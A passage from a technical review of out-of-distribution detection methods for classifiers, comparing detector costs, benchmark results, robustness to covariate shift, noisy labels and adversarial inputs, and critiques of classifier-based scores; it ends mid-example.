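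The detectors that did best on small datasets did not do best on ImageNet. CTM was the strongest single choice on the CIFAR-scale convolutional networks but did poorly on the 47 ImageNet models. Mahalanobis++ rarely reached a top group on the small datasets but won more often than any other detector on ImageNet.

### What each kind of score costs

Detection rates are only part of the comparison, because some scores need far more memory, computation or tuning than others.

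| Kind of score | What the user stores | Extra work per input | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, maximum logit, energy | Nothing | Almost none | None |
| ODIN | Nothing | A gradient and a second run | Temperature, size of the pixel change |
| ReAct, ASH | At most a cap | An edit of the features | A percentile |
| Mahalanobis | Class means, covariance matrix | One distance per class | None |
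| Nearest neighbours | All training features | A search through them | Number of neighbours |
| ViM | Directions that span the principal space | A projection | Number of directions |
| Density or reconstruction of the input | A separate generative model | One to thousands of runs | Model design, often noise levels |

Zhang and colleagues timed the methods on batches of 200 ImageNet pictures. The softmax score, the maximum logit and ReAct added little to the network's normal running time, but they report that nearest neighbours and ASH can increase it by orders of magnitude. The result for ASH is surprising because it only edits activations. It may be slow because it has to find a percentile among each input's own activations, and a better implementation might be faster. Methods that average over many runs multiply the network's running time. *A Systematic Analysis*, for example, used 50 runs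 per input for versions of its scores that switch off random parts of the network.

Zhang and colleagues class both Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours as needing a lot of memory, because both use the features of the training data. But Mahalanobis needs those features only once, to estimate its means and covariance matrix. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the means and matrix contain about 6.2 million numbers, which take up 50 megabytes at eight bytes each, while nearest neighbours needs 20 gigabytes. Storing a feature vector for every training picture also creates a privacy risk, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because an attacker might use the vectors to recover information about the pictures. This could rule out nearest neighbours for medical records even where there is enough memory.

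Benchmarks supply the outliers used for tuning, so the need for tuning is easy to overlook. A user without outliers can still run the softmax or Mahalanobis score exactly as tested, but has to guess the best percentile for ASH or reuse one chosen for someone else's network.

### Why generative models are missing

OpenOOD v1.5 contains no scores based on a generative model's likelihood or reconstruction error. Zhang and colleagues say they left these out because the benchmark assumes that the user already has a classifier, generative detectors need their own architectures and training procedures, and nobody had yet shown that such detectors work at the scale of ImageNet. They also consider generative detectors generally less competitive.

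That last judgement is plausible because likelihoods often fail on house numbers, but OpenOOD doesn't test it. The papers on generative detectors mostly use small images and pairs of very different datasets, with few of the near-OOD sets on which classifier-based scores do poorly. Li and colleagues' later test of a diffusion model on ImageNet gave mixed results. No common test yet compares the best diffusion detectors with ASH or Mahalanobis++.

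### Choosing a score without knowing the outliers

A user who knows the network but not the future outliers can start with results for similar networks. In *A Systematic Analysis*, Mahalanobis++ was the best single choice on average over all eight OOD sets for the ImageNet models based on ViT-B/16, Swin and ConvNeXt. fDBD, which scores inputs by their distance to the decision boundary, was best for the ResNet-50s. These scores were chosen after the test results were known, so a different score may be best for a new model.

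If no similar network has been tested, the user can look for the score with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best score. In the OpenOOD table, ASH is the best of the seven in both ImageNet columns but 15 points below the best in both CIFAR-10 columns. ViM is at most 6.1 points below the best in any column, and energy at most 6.3. Energy is not the best in any column, but it is a sensible default because it needs no stored data or tuning. Similarly, among the 47 ImageNet models, Mahalanobis++ was the best score most often, but NNGuide had a smaller average shortfall from the best.

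*A Systematic Analysis* also tries to predict good scores from the network itself, without OOD data. Training tends to pull the features of each class into a tight cluster and to line up the class means with the weights of the last layer. The study measures how far this has gone and uses the result to shortlist scores, typically about eight of the 22. It fits the prediction rule on VGG-13 networks and tests it on ResNet-18s. The best score on the shortlist fell short of the best of all 22 by 55% to 80% less than CTM did.

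This comparison favours the shortlist because it counts only the best of eight scores, and the user doesn't know which one that is. Random shortlists of the same size are a fairer baseline. On the ResNet-18s, the predicted shortlists did clearly better, with an average shortfall on near-OOD inputs of 0.93, against 1.46 for the random ones (in the study's units). On the 47 ImageNet models, the averages were 1.05 and 1.25, a difference that was not statistically significant. The method therefore helps narrow the choice of score for closely related convolutional networks, but has shown little benefit for other models.

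A small sample of real outliers is far more informative than ID data alone. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) tested nine scores on image-text models such as CLIP, first with everyday photographs and then with microscope images of bowel tissue. With the base version of CLIP, the energy score's AUROC was 98.5% for iNaturalist photographs but 43.6% for unfamiliar tissue types, and the softmax score's fell from 87.9% to 29.9%. Because these tissue results are below 50%, both scores usually rated OOD tissue as more normal than ID tissue. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell only from 93.1% to 79.6%. Such a reversal can't be detected from ID data alone, because it depends on where the OOD scores lie.

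SABRE, which Wisell and Sekeh published in August 2026, measures the AUROC A of each score on a small labelled sample from the place of use, and gives the score the weight

w = max(0, 2A − 1)

A score with an AUROC of 80% gets a weight of 0.6, and one at or below 50% gets a weight of 0. For each new image, a language model selects the next score to compute, up to a budget of three. A second model summarises the evidence so far, and a third manages the weights. The final result is the weighted average of the chosen scores on a common scale.

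| Method, on the tissue images | AUROC | Scores computed per image |
|---|---|---|
| All nine scores, equal weights | 68.6% | 9 |
| All nine scores, SABRE's weights | 78.7% | 9 |
| Random choice of scores, SABRE's weights | 76.6% | 2.3 |
| SABRE | 76.3% | 2.6 |
| Best single score | 79.9% | 1 |

The weights account for the improvement. Wisell and Sekeh acknowledge that choosing scores at random worked as well as letting a language model choose them. The budget includes only calls to the detectors, not the running time of the language models. Most of the nine scores start from the same image features, so computing all of them may well take less computation than using a language model with eight billion parameters to choose among them.

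The best single score did better than SABRE on this test. The labelled sample already provides an AUROC for each score, so a user could pick the highest, although Wisell and Sekeh object that a user can't identify the best score in advance. Even picking a slightly worse score would have made little difference here, since Mahalanobis and the four related scores that Wisell and Sekeh propose all had AUROCs between 75% and 80% on their validation images.

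SABRE worked with as few as 50 labelled examples. Its AUROC was 78.1% with 50 and 72.0% with 200, so it didn't rise steadily with more examples. Each test used 500 images, which gives a standard error of about two points. On a third tissue dataset, no score did much better than chance with the base version of CLIP, so choosing among the scores couldn't have helped.

The labelled sample has to include outliers, so SABRE still requires some knowledge of them. A user who has none can use artificial ones. Kaur and colleagues set the weights of their combined score using ID images altered to mislead the classifier. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the combined score detected 85.9% of house-number images, compared with 72.9% for Mahalanobis. How well such weights work depends on how closely the artificial outliers resemble the real ones.

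## Shifted inputs, wrong labels and adversarial inputs

The comparisons so far mostly used clean test images, classifiers trained on carefully checked labels, and inputs that nobody had tampered with. A detector may be deployed where none of these conditions hold.

### Known classes that look different

OpenOOD v1.5 includes a harder version of its ImageNet tests, called full-spectrum detection. Zhang and colleagues keep the same OOD sets but add images with covariate shift to the ID set, so a detector has to accept a blurred photo of a dog and still flag an unknown animal. The added images include 10,000 corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, with 15 kinds of damage at five strengths; 30,000 pictures of known classes in other styles, such as drawings, from ImageNet-R; and 10,000 newly collected photographs from ImageNet-V2.

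Most detectors lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K. The table averages the results that *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports for each of the two near-OOD sets. The last column is a weighted average of the other two, because AUROC is an average over ID inputs and the enlarged ID set contains 45,000 ordinary images and 50,000 shifted ones.

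| Score | Ordinary ID images | Ordinary and shifted | Shifted only (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 60.8% | 47% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 56.6% | 39% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 62.1% | 49% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1% | 51.8% | 34% |
| ViM | 72.1% | 52.5% | 35% |

All five scores usually rate a shifted image of a known class as more out-of-distribution than a clean image of an unknown class. Nearest neighbours and ViM degrade most, probably because they measure how unusual the features are, and a drawing of a dog has unusual features even if the classifier recognizes the dog. Relative Mahalanobis may degrade less because a change of style increases both the class distance and the background distance, so subtracting one from the other removes part of the effect. Energy may degrade more than the softmax probability because it also falls when damage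 to an image lowers all the logits together.

The size of the drop also depends on the mix of images. On ImageNet-200, the near-OOD AUROC of the softmax score falls from 83.3% to 54.4%. All the ImageNet-R pictures belong to those 200 classes, so they make up most of the enlarged ID set. The full-spectrum figures therefore don't predict how much a detector's AUROC will fall with a particular camera or in bad weather.

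Changing the training helps somewhat. MOS, which sorts the classes into groups and trains the network to recognize both group and class, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best result was 69.7%, from AugMix training combined with SHE, a score that compares an input's features with the average for the predicted class. SHE reached only 61.2% with ordinary training. Its far-OOD result was about 83% with either kind of training. Zhang and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a large network pretrained without labels, with a simple classifier on top. It detected OOD inputs better than a conventionally trained transformer of the same size in both the standard and the full-spectrum tests.

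### Is flagging a shifted image an error?

*COOkeD* (2025) follows the usual convention and counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution. Zhang and colleagues argue against flagging them. A person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurred dog something new, and a system that withholds its answer on every flagged input loses the correct answers it would have given on shifted images.

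The second reason matters only if the classifier is usually right about those images, and in the full-spectrum test it usually isn't. Accuracy was 54.4% on the enlarged ID set and 76.2% on ordinary images, which implies about 35% on the shifted images alone. Withholding the answer on all the shifted images would prevent nearly two wrong answers for every right answer lost. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure can make classifiers even less accurate on shifted images.

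*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues, against the convention, that detectors should catch covariate shifts because they can make the network's output unreliable. This fits the ImageNet figures, but it would be a poor rule for a classifier that stays accurate in the new conditions. A developer can settle the question for a particular system by labelling a sample of shifted images and measuring the classifier's accuracy on those the detector flags. If the classifier is mostly right, the flags are false alarms, and a lower threshold or recalibration may be enough.

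Even a justified flag does not indicate what to do next. Someone can retake a blurred photograph, but a new kind of object needs a person to identify it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly argues that different kinds of covariate shift carry different risks and need different remedies. A single score with a single threshold cannot distinguish these cases.

### Classifiers trained on wrong labels

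Training labels often contain errors, especially when they come from crowd workers or websites. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested how such errors affect 20 post-hoc detectors. They trained three kinds of network on 22 sets of labels: four clean sets, six with real human or web errors, and twelve with artificial errors at the same rates. They trained each combination three times and saved two versions from each run, which gave 396 classifiers. The test labels were always clean.

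The median AUROC over all detectors and models fell by more than 5% with only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong. The table shows AUROCs for the real errors, with about 40% of labels wrong. Clothing1M is a set of pictures from shopping websites. The Gram score is based on correlations between activations in many layers.

| Score | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, wrong labels | Clothing1M, clean | Clothing1M, wrong labels |
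|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 91.3% | 82.5% | 77.6% | 66.0% |
| Energy | 91.3% | 83.0% | 85.2% | 76.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 85.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 91.0% |
| Gram | 94.5% | 88.6% | 91.0% | 89.1% |

Feature-based scores performed best overall, but these figures are optimistic because each comes from whichever network, training run and saved version gave that detector its best result. Gram was especially dependent on the network, working well with a ResNet-18 but often doing worse than chance with the other two designs.

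Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found the reason for the decline by splitting the ID test images into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. If a is the classifier's accuracy, then

AUROC = a × (AUROC for correct ID inputs) + (1 − a) × (AUROC for misclassified ID inputs)

For the maximum softmax probability, the typical AUROC for misclassified inputs was about 50%, however accurate the classifier was. If the AUROC is 92% for correctly classified inputs and 50% for misclassified ones, the overall AUROC is 89.9% when the classifier's accuracy is 95%. If wrong labels reduce the accuracy to 65%, the overall AUROC falls to 77.3%, even though the detector separates each group from the OOD inputs as well as before. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median AUROC of at least 60% on misclassified inputs, and all four use features.

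This also qualifies the advice to improve OOD detection by making the classifier more accurate. Higher accuracy leaves fewer misclassified inputs, but it doesn't help the detector tell the remaining ones from OOD inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ask whether detectors should accept misclassified ID inputs, since flagging them would prevent errors. If a system only has to avoid wrong answers, confusing misclassified inputs with OOD inputs is harmless. It matters when the two need different responses, for example if OOD images go to a team that looks for new classes.

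The kind of labelling error mattered as well as the number. Errors spread evenly over all images usually harmed detection more than the same number of human errors, which are concentrated on ambiguous images and similar classes. Evenly spread errors lower the network's confidence on all images, whereas human errors let it stay confident on easy ones. Stopping training before the network had memorized the wrong labels helped almost all detectors.

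The Mahalanobis score worked better with class means and a covariance matrix computed from the large noisy training set than from a few clean validation images, even when over 30% of the training labels were wrong. Having more data apparently mattered more than having cleaner labels.

### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Many training methods can recover high accuracy despite wrong labels, for example by identifying suspicious labels and ignoring or replacing them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues did not test these methods, but *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) reports that they are largely ineffective for OOD detection because they aim to correct predictions for known classes, not to produce features that distinguish unknown classes from known ones.

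*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) compared seven such methods, mainly using the energy score, and reached a similar conclusion. With random noise in half of the CIFAR-100 training labels, six methods had accuracies between 74.6% and 79.3%, but their near-OOD AUROCs ranged from 47.8% to 77.4%. A method called RRL had the lowest AUROC, although its accuracy was less than five points below the highest. With noise in 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, RRL reached an accuracy of 95.9% but a near-OOD AUROC of only 54.2%.

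In one comparison, the DivideMix method made fewer errors with noisy labels than ordinary training did with clean labels. But its AUROC for separating misclassified in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution inputs fell from about 71% to about 50%.

The pattern did not hold on Food-101N, a set of food pictures with real labelling errors, where RRL had both the highest accuracy and the best OOD detection. Mao and colleagues trained each method only once per setting, so small differences mean little. Mahalanobis and similar alternatives did not beat the energy score in their spot checks, so the advantage of feature-based scores may not carry over to networks trained with these methods.

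As a partial remedy, Mao and colleagues generate artificial outliers near the class boundaries during training and widen the energy gap between them and trusted ID images. They tested this mainly with one training method, and it improved far-OOD detection more consistently than near-OOD detection. Mislabelled images can also belong to none of the classes, such as a picture of a curtain labelled as a shirt. *Learning with Open-world Noisy Data via Class-independent Margin in Dual Representation Space* (2025) extends the problem to training sets that contain such images.

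### Deliberately altered inputs

An attacker can try to mislead a detector by making small, carefully chosen changes to an input, which people often won't notice. Because the threshold is fixed, the changes only have to move the score across it. Lowering the score of an ID input causes a false alarm, and raising the score of an OOD input gets it accepted. An attacker might use false alarms to overload the people who review them.

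Stoica and colleagues measured both effects for several scores and proposed a defence called ROSS, in May 2026. It works with an already trained network:

1. Make 25 copies of the input and add random noise to each.
2. Compute an existing score, such as the maximum softmax probability, for every copy.
3. Take the median m of the 25 scores, and their median distance d from m.
4. If m is above a cut-off c, raise the score, and raise it more if d is small. The cut-off is the 5th percentile of the medians on held-out ID data.

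The formula is

S(x) = min(c, m) + max(0, m − c) × (1 + λ/d)

where λ is 0.05 in the main experiments. Suppose c is 0.6 and two inputs both have a median of 0.8. If d is 0.01 for one and 0.05 for the other, their final scores are 1.8 and 1.0. An input with a median of 0.5 keeps that score whatever its d.

The bonus is based on the idea that noise should change the scores of ID inputs less than those of OOD inputs. This held on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, where the stability measure alone had AUROCs of 34% and 38%. On those two datasets, the full ROSS score did no better than the plain median.

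The bonus also makes no difference under the usual 95% rule. A ROSS score is above c exactly when the median is above c, so a detector with its threshold at c accepts the same inputs whether it uses the ROSS score or the median alone. The bonus changes decisions only at stricter thresholds. But the paper reports different FPR95 values for the two scores, so it evidently uses the reversed version of FPR95.

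### Results and cost of smoothing

The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD sets. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4 or 8 steps on a scale of 255. The unsmoothed results without attack come from *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which used the same kind of network and the same OOD sets.

| Score | No attack | ID scores lowered, 4 steps | OOD scores raised, 4 steps | ID scores lowered, 8 steps | OOD scores raised, 8 steps |
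|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.8% | 48.7% | 25.1% | 27.9% | 3.8% |
| The same with ROSS | 84.2% | 69.7% | 70.0% | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| Energy | 90.0% | 51.2% | 22.9% | 20.8% | 3.2% |
| The same with ROSS | 84.4% | 71.5% | 70.0% | 57.0% | 51.2% |

Without a defence, four steps are enough for attacks that raise OOD scores to push both scores' AUROC below chance. fDBD, the distance to the decision boundary, did somewhat better in the same test, with an AUROC of 43.5%. ROSS raised that to 74.6%, the best result at this strength. At eight steps, the smoothed scores are also close to chance. On CIFAR-100, the eight-step attack on OOD inputs left PRO-GEN, an earlier defence, with an AUROC of 3.9% and ROSS with 43.9%, which is 40 points higher but still below chance.

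ROSS protects about equally well against attacks that raise scores and attacks that lower them. PRO alters each input to lower its score before classifying it, which protects somewhat against attacks that lower scores but much less against those that raise them. With fDBD as the base score, PRO's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 72.4% against the four-step attack that lowers scores and 47.6% against the one that raises them.

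The main drawback is poorer detection without an attack. ROSS loses five to six points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, with GEN as the base score, it reaches 69.8%, while the RAS paper reports 80.2% for unsmoothed GEN. The loss on ImageNet is only 0.4 points, but Stoica and colleagues did not report attacks there. The amount of noise controls the trade-off. On CIFAR-10, a quarter of the usual noise gave an AUROC of 91.2% without an attack but only 18.9% against the strongest attack.

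Running time rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image in the test, because the graphics card processed the 25 copies in parallel. The network still does 25 times the work, so the delay could be much longer for large images or on a busy machine. Five copies gave nearly the same protection as 25.

The main attacks targeted the original score, not ROSS. Stoica and colleagues also tried attacks designed against ROSS and found them weaker, with AUROCs about three points higher, but this was a smaller test on CIFAR-10 by the developers of ROSS. They acknowledge that defending against stronger attacks may still require networks trained on adversarial examples. Such training takes a lot of compute and gives up the advantage of a post-hoc method, which is that the network doesn't need to be retrained.

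### What a certificate can guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter a particular decision, whatever method the attacker uses. Chiang, Curry and colleagues proved such a bound for median smoothing in 2020, in work on object detection. Let σ be the standard deviation of the added noise, and r the total size of the attacker's change, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The median score after the change must then lie between two percentiles of the noisy scores before it:

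Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For r = σ/2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If even the 31st percentile of an input's noisy scores is above τ, no change of that size can get the input flagged. Likewise, if the 69th percentile of a flagged input is below τ, no such change can get it accepted.

The bound weakens quickly as the change grows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by two steps out of 255 gives r = 0.43 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. With σ = 0.1 on the same scale, the two percentiles are below 0.001% and above 99.999%, so the bound allows almost any median. ROSS's resistance to these attacks is therefore an experimental result that the bound does not guarantee. Adding more noise would extend the guarantee but make detection worse.

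The proof also concerns the exact median over all possible noise, but a detector has only a sample. It needs many more than 25 copies to estimate the outer percentiles reliably, and even then the certificate holds only with high probability. A certified decision can also be wrong. If the detector already accepts a picture of an airplane as a cat, the certificate may guarantee that it will keep accepting slightly altered versions of that picture.

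## Whether the scores answer the right question

Every score computed from a classifier relies on the assumption that the classifier's features or outputs contain what a detector needs to recognise a new class. Li, Lu and colleagues reject this assumption. Their machine learning conference paper, *Position* (2025), directs the argument at supervised classifiers, and the extended version also applies it to density models.

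The argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards a classifier only for telling its own classes apart, so it need not learn what distinguishes those classes from new ones.
2. A distance score therefore measures whether an input's features are unusual, and an output score measures how sure the classifier is about which known class to choose.
3. Neither is the probability that the input comes from another distribution. An OOD input can have ordinary features and a confident label, and an ID input can have unusual features or an uncertain label.
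4. Some errors are therefore irreducible, meaning that no better score computed from the same classifier can remove them.

It is hard to dispute that what the third step describes can happen. How much it matters depends on how often it happens, which Li and colleagues tested in several experiments.

### Missing information and unused information

In the simplest experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), then gave it pictures of dogs. In a plot of the two main directions of the features, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

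A Mahalanobis score can perform poorly even when the features contain useful information, because the score may not use it. To test whether the features or the score caused the errors, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled examples of both ID and OOD features. A real detector has no such examples. They used four networks trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist as the OOD sets, and tested each oracle on features it had not been trained on. They attribute the oracle's remaining error to indistinguishable features.

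To help the Mahalanobis score, they also ran PCA on the ID and OOD features together and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the best AUROC. The improvement shows how much irrelevant features had worsened the score's performance.

Suppose the ordinary Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 75%, the score with selected directions reaches 86%, and the oracle reaches 90%. Of the 25 points between the ordinary score and a perfect one, 10 come from indistinguishable features, 11 from irrelevant ones, and 4 from other causes.

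In the real tests, selecting directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap to the oracle. These networks had therefore learned much of what was needed to recognise the new classes, but the score gave too much weight to everything else.

The useful directions also depended on the OOD set. For the smaller transformer, using the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs considerably worse. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are designed to reduce the effect of irrelevant directions using only ID data. On ImageNet-OOD, they performed little better than plain Mahalanobis for the transformers, and sometimes worse.

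These results support the fourth step less directly than the paper suggests. Much of the measured error comes from not knowing which features matter, and a developer could remove some of it with a good guess. Müller and Hein's unit-length scaling is such a guess. It needs no OOD data and improved the Mahalanobis score on nearly all the models they tested.

### Whether the oracle sets a limit

Li and colleagues describe the oracle as a proxy for the best possible feature score, then treat its error as a limit that no feature score can beat. But a linear classifier's error does not set such a limit. Suppose the ID data form two tight classes, at −3 and 3 along a single feature, and the OOD inputs lie at 0. A linear score must rise or fall steadily along that feature, so it ranks one ID class above the OOD inputs and the other below them, and its AUROC is 50%. Using the negative distance to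 the nearest class mean as the score separates ID from OOD inputs perfectly, without any OOD examples.

The best possible detector for a given set of features uses the ratio of their ID and OOD densities. Its boundary can be curved, which a linear oracle cannot reproduce. An oracle trained on a limited sample may also fall short of the best linear classifier. Its error is therefore only an estimate of the irreducible error, and may be too high. Even so, in a comparison of twelve models, the oracle consistently beat the best of six ordinary scores, including Mahalanobis, energy and ViM.

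The limit also applies only to one layer of one network. A dog that looks like a cat in the last layer may look different in an earlier layer, or in a network trained on more classes. Calling the error "irreducible" means only that a developer cannot remove it while keeping the same features.

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) worked independently of Li and colleagues and found a similar gap between oracles and detectors in other data. Across 19 tests with seven datasets, a linear classifier trained on OOD labels had AUROCs between 87% and 100%, and no detector fitted to ID data alone closed the gap.

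Balachandran also shows that a mistake in the test can produce such a gap. In one test on scanned documents, memos were the OOD class, but both the network's training data and the data used to fit the detector included memos. The detector under study, which measures how the features change when parts of the network are switched off, had an AUROC of 32.6%, while the oracle reached 100%. The detector had correctly scored memos as familiar. The table shows the results after Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the networks.

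| Method | Memos in the training data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detector under study | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.5% | 93.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.4% | 92.4% |
| Oracle | 100% | 98.5% |

This mistake probably does not explain the results of Li and colleagues. Balachandran looked for the same pattern, a nearly perfect oracle alongside poor detectors, in 24 standard combinations of ID and OOD data and found it in only one, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. Balachandran attributes this exception to the difficulty of that pair.

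Even in tests without the mistake, the gap between the detectors and the oracle was about 5 points for memos but at least 28 for a newsgroup about Mac computers, where the detectors had AUROCs between 51% and 60% and the oracle reached 88.2%. The share of error that a better score could remove therefore has to be measured for each case.

### Uncertain familiar inputs and confident new ones

Output scores also have a problem when a classifier has good reason to be unsure about an ID input. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations from an earlier project to find these photographs, and the classifiers were much less certain about them than about other ID images. When they used only photographs with several valid labels as ID inputs, output scores had an AUROC of only about 60% against ImageNet-OOD.

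That figure is for the hardest part of the ID data, and its effect on the overall result depends on the size of that part. If 15% of ID images had an AUROC of 60% and the rest had 80%, the overall AUROC would be 77%.

The opposite error is more dangerous because the classifier gives a confident wrong answer. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled many of them as trucks, nearly as confidently as it labelled real trucks. The ImageNet classifiers had a similar weakness on pictures of striped textures, where every output score Li and colleagues tested performed close to chance.

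They also measured output scores for 14 networks on three OOD sets. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and above 60% for the maximum logit, energy and entropy. The table gives the softmax results for three of the networks.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 71.0% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 66.2% | 70.3% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 55.1% | 62.7% |

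These averages show that output scores perform poorly, but they don't show that the errors are irreducible. In the tests by Müller and Hein, Mahalanobis++ had a much lower average FPR95 than the softmax score on the same models, so a large part of the error came from the choice of score. The figures also depend on the set-up. Li and colleagues report an FPR95 of 68.4% for the energy score with a ResNet-50 on iNaturalist, while the kernel PCA experiments gave 55.7% for the same combination. The two groups may have used different iNaturalist photographs.

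The language test used BART, a text model trained on Multi-NLI to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on ID data was 96.3%. Li and colleagues used two OOD sets: SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia text. On SNLI, FPR95 was between 95.0% and 95.7%. A random score would have an FPR95 of 95%, so the output scores did no better than chance. For QNLI, the paper's main text gives values above 92%, but its detailed results range from 82.6% to 88.4%.

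The SNLI result counts less against the scores than it seems to, because SNLI has the same three labels as Multi-NLI. It is therefore a covariate shift, and a good model should be able to answer its questions. Li and colleagues recommend that models handle mild covariate shifts instead of flagging them. They note that designers build networks to give the same output when an input changes in ways that don't affect its label, so the output is a poor signal of such changes. QNLI, which asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question, is a better example of a new task, and the scores did slightly better than chance on it.

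### The case against ensembles

A natural reply is to measure a different kind of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input itself, such as a photograph that shows both a cat and a dog. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little training data to know which model is right. An ensemble of networks can estimate the two separately:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

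The disagreement term is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, and it estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two networks both give a photograph 50% for cat and 50% for dog. The entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy are both 0.693, so the disagreement, which is the difference between them, is 0. If one network instead gives 99% for cat and the other 99% for dog, the average prediction is still 50% for each, but the average entropy falls to 0.056 and the disagreement rises to 0.637. Using disagreement as the score could therefore avoid false alarms on images that are merely ambiguous.

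Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about labels. With unlimited ID data, only one set of parameters would remain plausible and disagreement between plausible models would vanish, but OOD inputs would still exist. To illustrate this, they trained a probabilistic last layer on fixed ResNet-18 features to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the range of plausible parameters narrowed and OOD detection fell towards the level of an ordinary single model.

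The objection holds where enough in-distribution (ID) data would determine the model's answer on every input, but ID data may not always do this. Suppose a classifier uses two features, and the second is 0 in every training example. No amount of such data determines the second feature's weight, so models that fit the data equally well can disagree about an input whose second feature is 5.

Disagreement of this kind between models can reveal inputs that vary in ways the training data didn't. But if the models use the same features, and a dog's features match a cat's, each model treats the dog as it would treat the cat, so their disagreement can't help detect the dog. Separately trained networks could learn different features, but an ensemble of them improved the softmax score only slightly in the ImageNet test described earlier.

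### The case against an "unknown" class

Another option is to train the classifier with an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues call this the most natural way to fix the mismatch, since the classifier then learns to estimate whether an input is OOD. But they question whether the outliers used in training will resemble those that appear in use.

One test used a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, plus an unknown class made up of cups and skyscrapers. When given pictures from the remaining classes, the model was good at flagging bottles and cans, since these resemble cups, but poor at flagging hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

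Two outlier classes are a very narrow sample of "everything else", so the test shows that an unknown class can fail, but not how well one would work with a broader set of outliers. In OpenOOD, outlier exposure with a much broader set clearly improved near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues give autonomous driving as an example where new inputs may differ every time, so no collection of outliers represents them well.

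### Scale and richly pretrained features

Networks that have learned much more than the ID classes pose the strongest challenge to the argument's first step. An ImageNet classifier has to distinguish 1,000 classes, and models such as DINOv2 learn from a huge collection of images without class labels.

Li and colleagues agree that scale helps, but found that it helped slowly on near-OOD inputs. Even with the largest DINOv2 model they tested, ViT-G/14, the oracle had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. This error is 1 minus the AUROC, not the share of images the detector misses. If ID and OOD scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 95% would correspond to an FPR95 of about 25%, so the remaining error is not small. The best ordinary score did worse than the oracle, though choosing the best directions for the Mahalanobis score recovered much of the difference.

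This result supports the claim that scale has not solved OOD detection, but it fits poorly with the explanation in the first step. DINOv2's features did not come from training on the ImageNet classes, so such training cannot explain why they fail to separate some OOD images. The images may be hard to tell apart, or a linear oracle may be too weak to separate them.

In a separate test of 54 models, Li and colleagues found that detection performance with the softmax score closely tracked ImageNet accuracy among weak and moderately good models. Above about 75% accuracy, the pretraining data mattered more. The AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes the classes in ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues concede that diverse pretraining with examples similar to the OOD inputs "softens the misspecification" of the softmax score.

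That concession matters in practice because a developer who uses a broadly pretrained model can draw on features learned from more than the ID classes. In tests by Ren and colleagues, the Mahalanobis score separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 far better with a fine-tuned pretrained transformer than with a network trained from scratch. But part of such gains may come from pretraining on classes that the test treats as new. In that case, the results are weak evidence of how well the score detects objects that are also missing from the pretraining data, such as a product not yet invented.

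### Catching errors instead of new distributions

A detector whose score doesn't measure whether an input is OOD may still be useful if it catches inputs that the classifier would get wrong. Suppose a system receives 1,000 ID inputs and 100 inputs from new classes. The classifier gets 200 of the ID inputs wrong and all 100 of the new-class inputs wrong. The detector flags 100 of the 200 ID errors, 40 of the 800 correctly classified inputs and 40 of the 100 new-class inputs.

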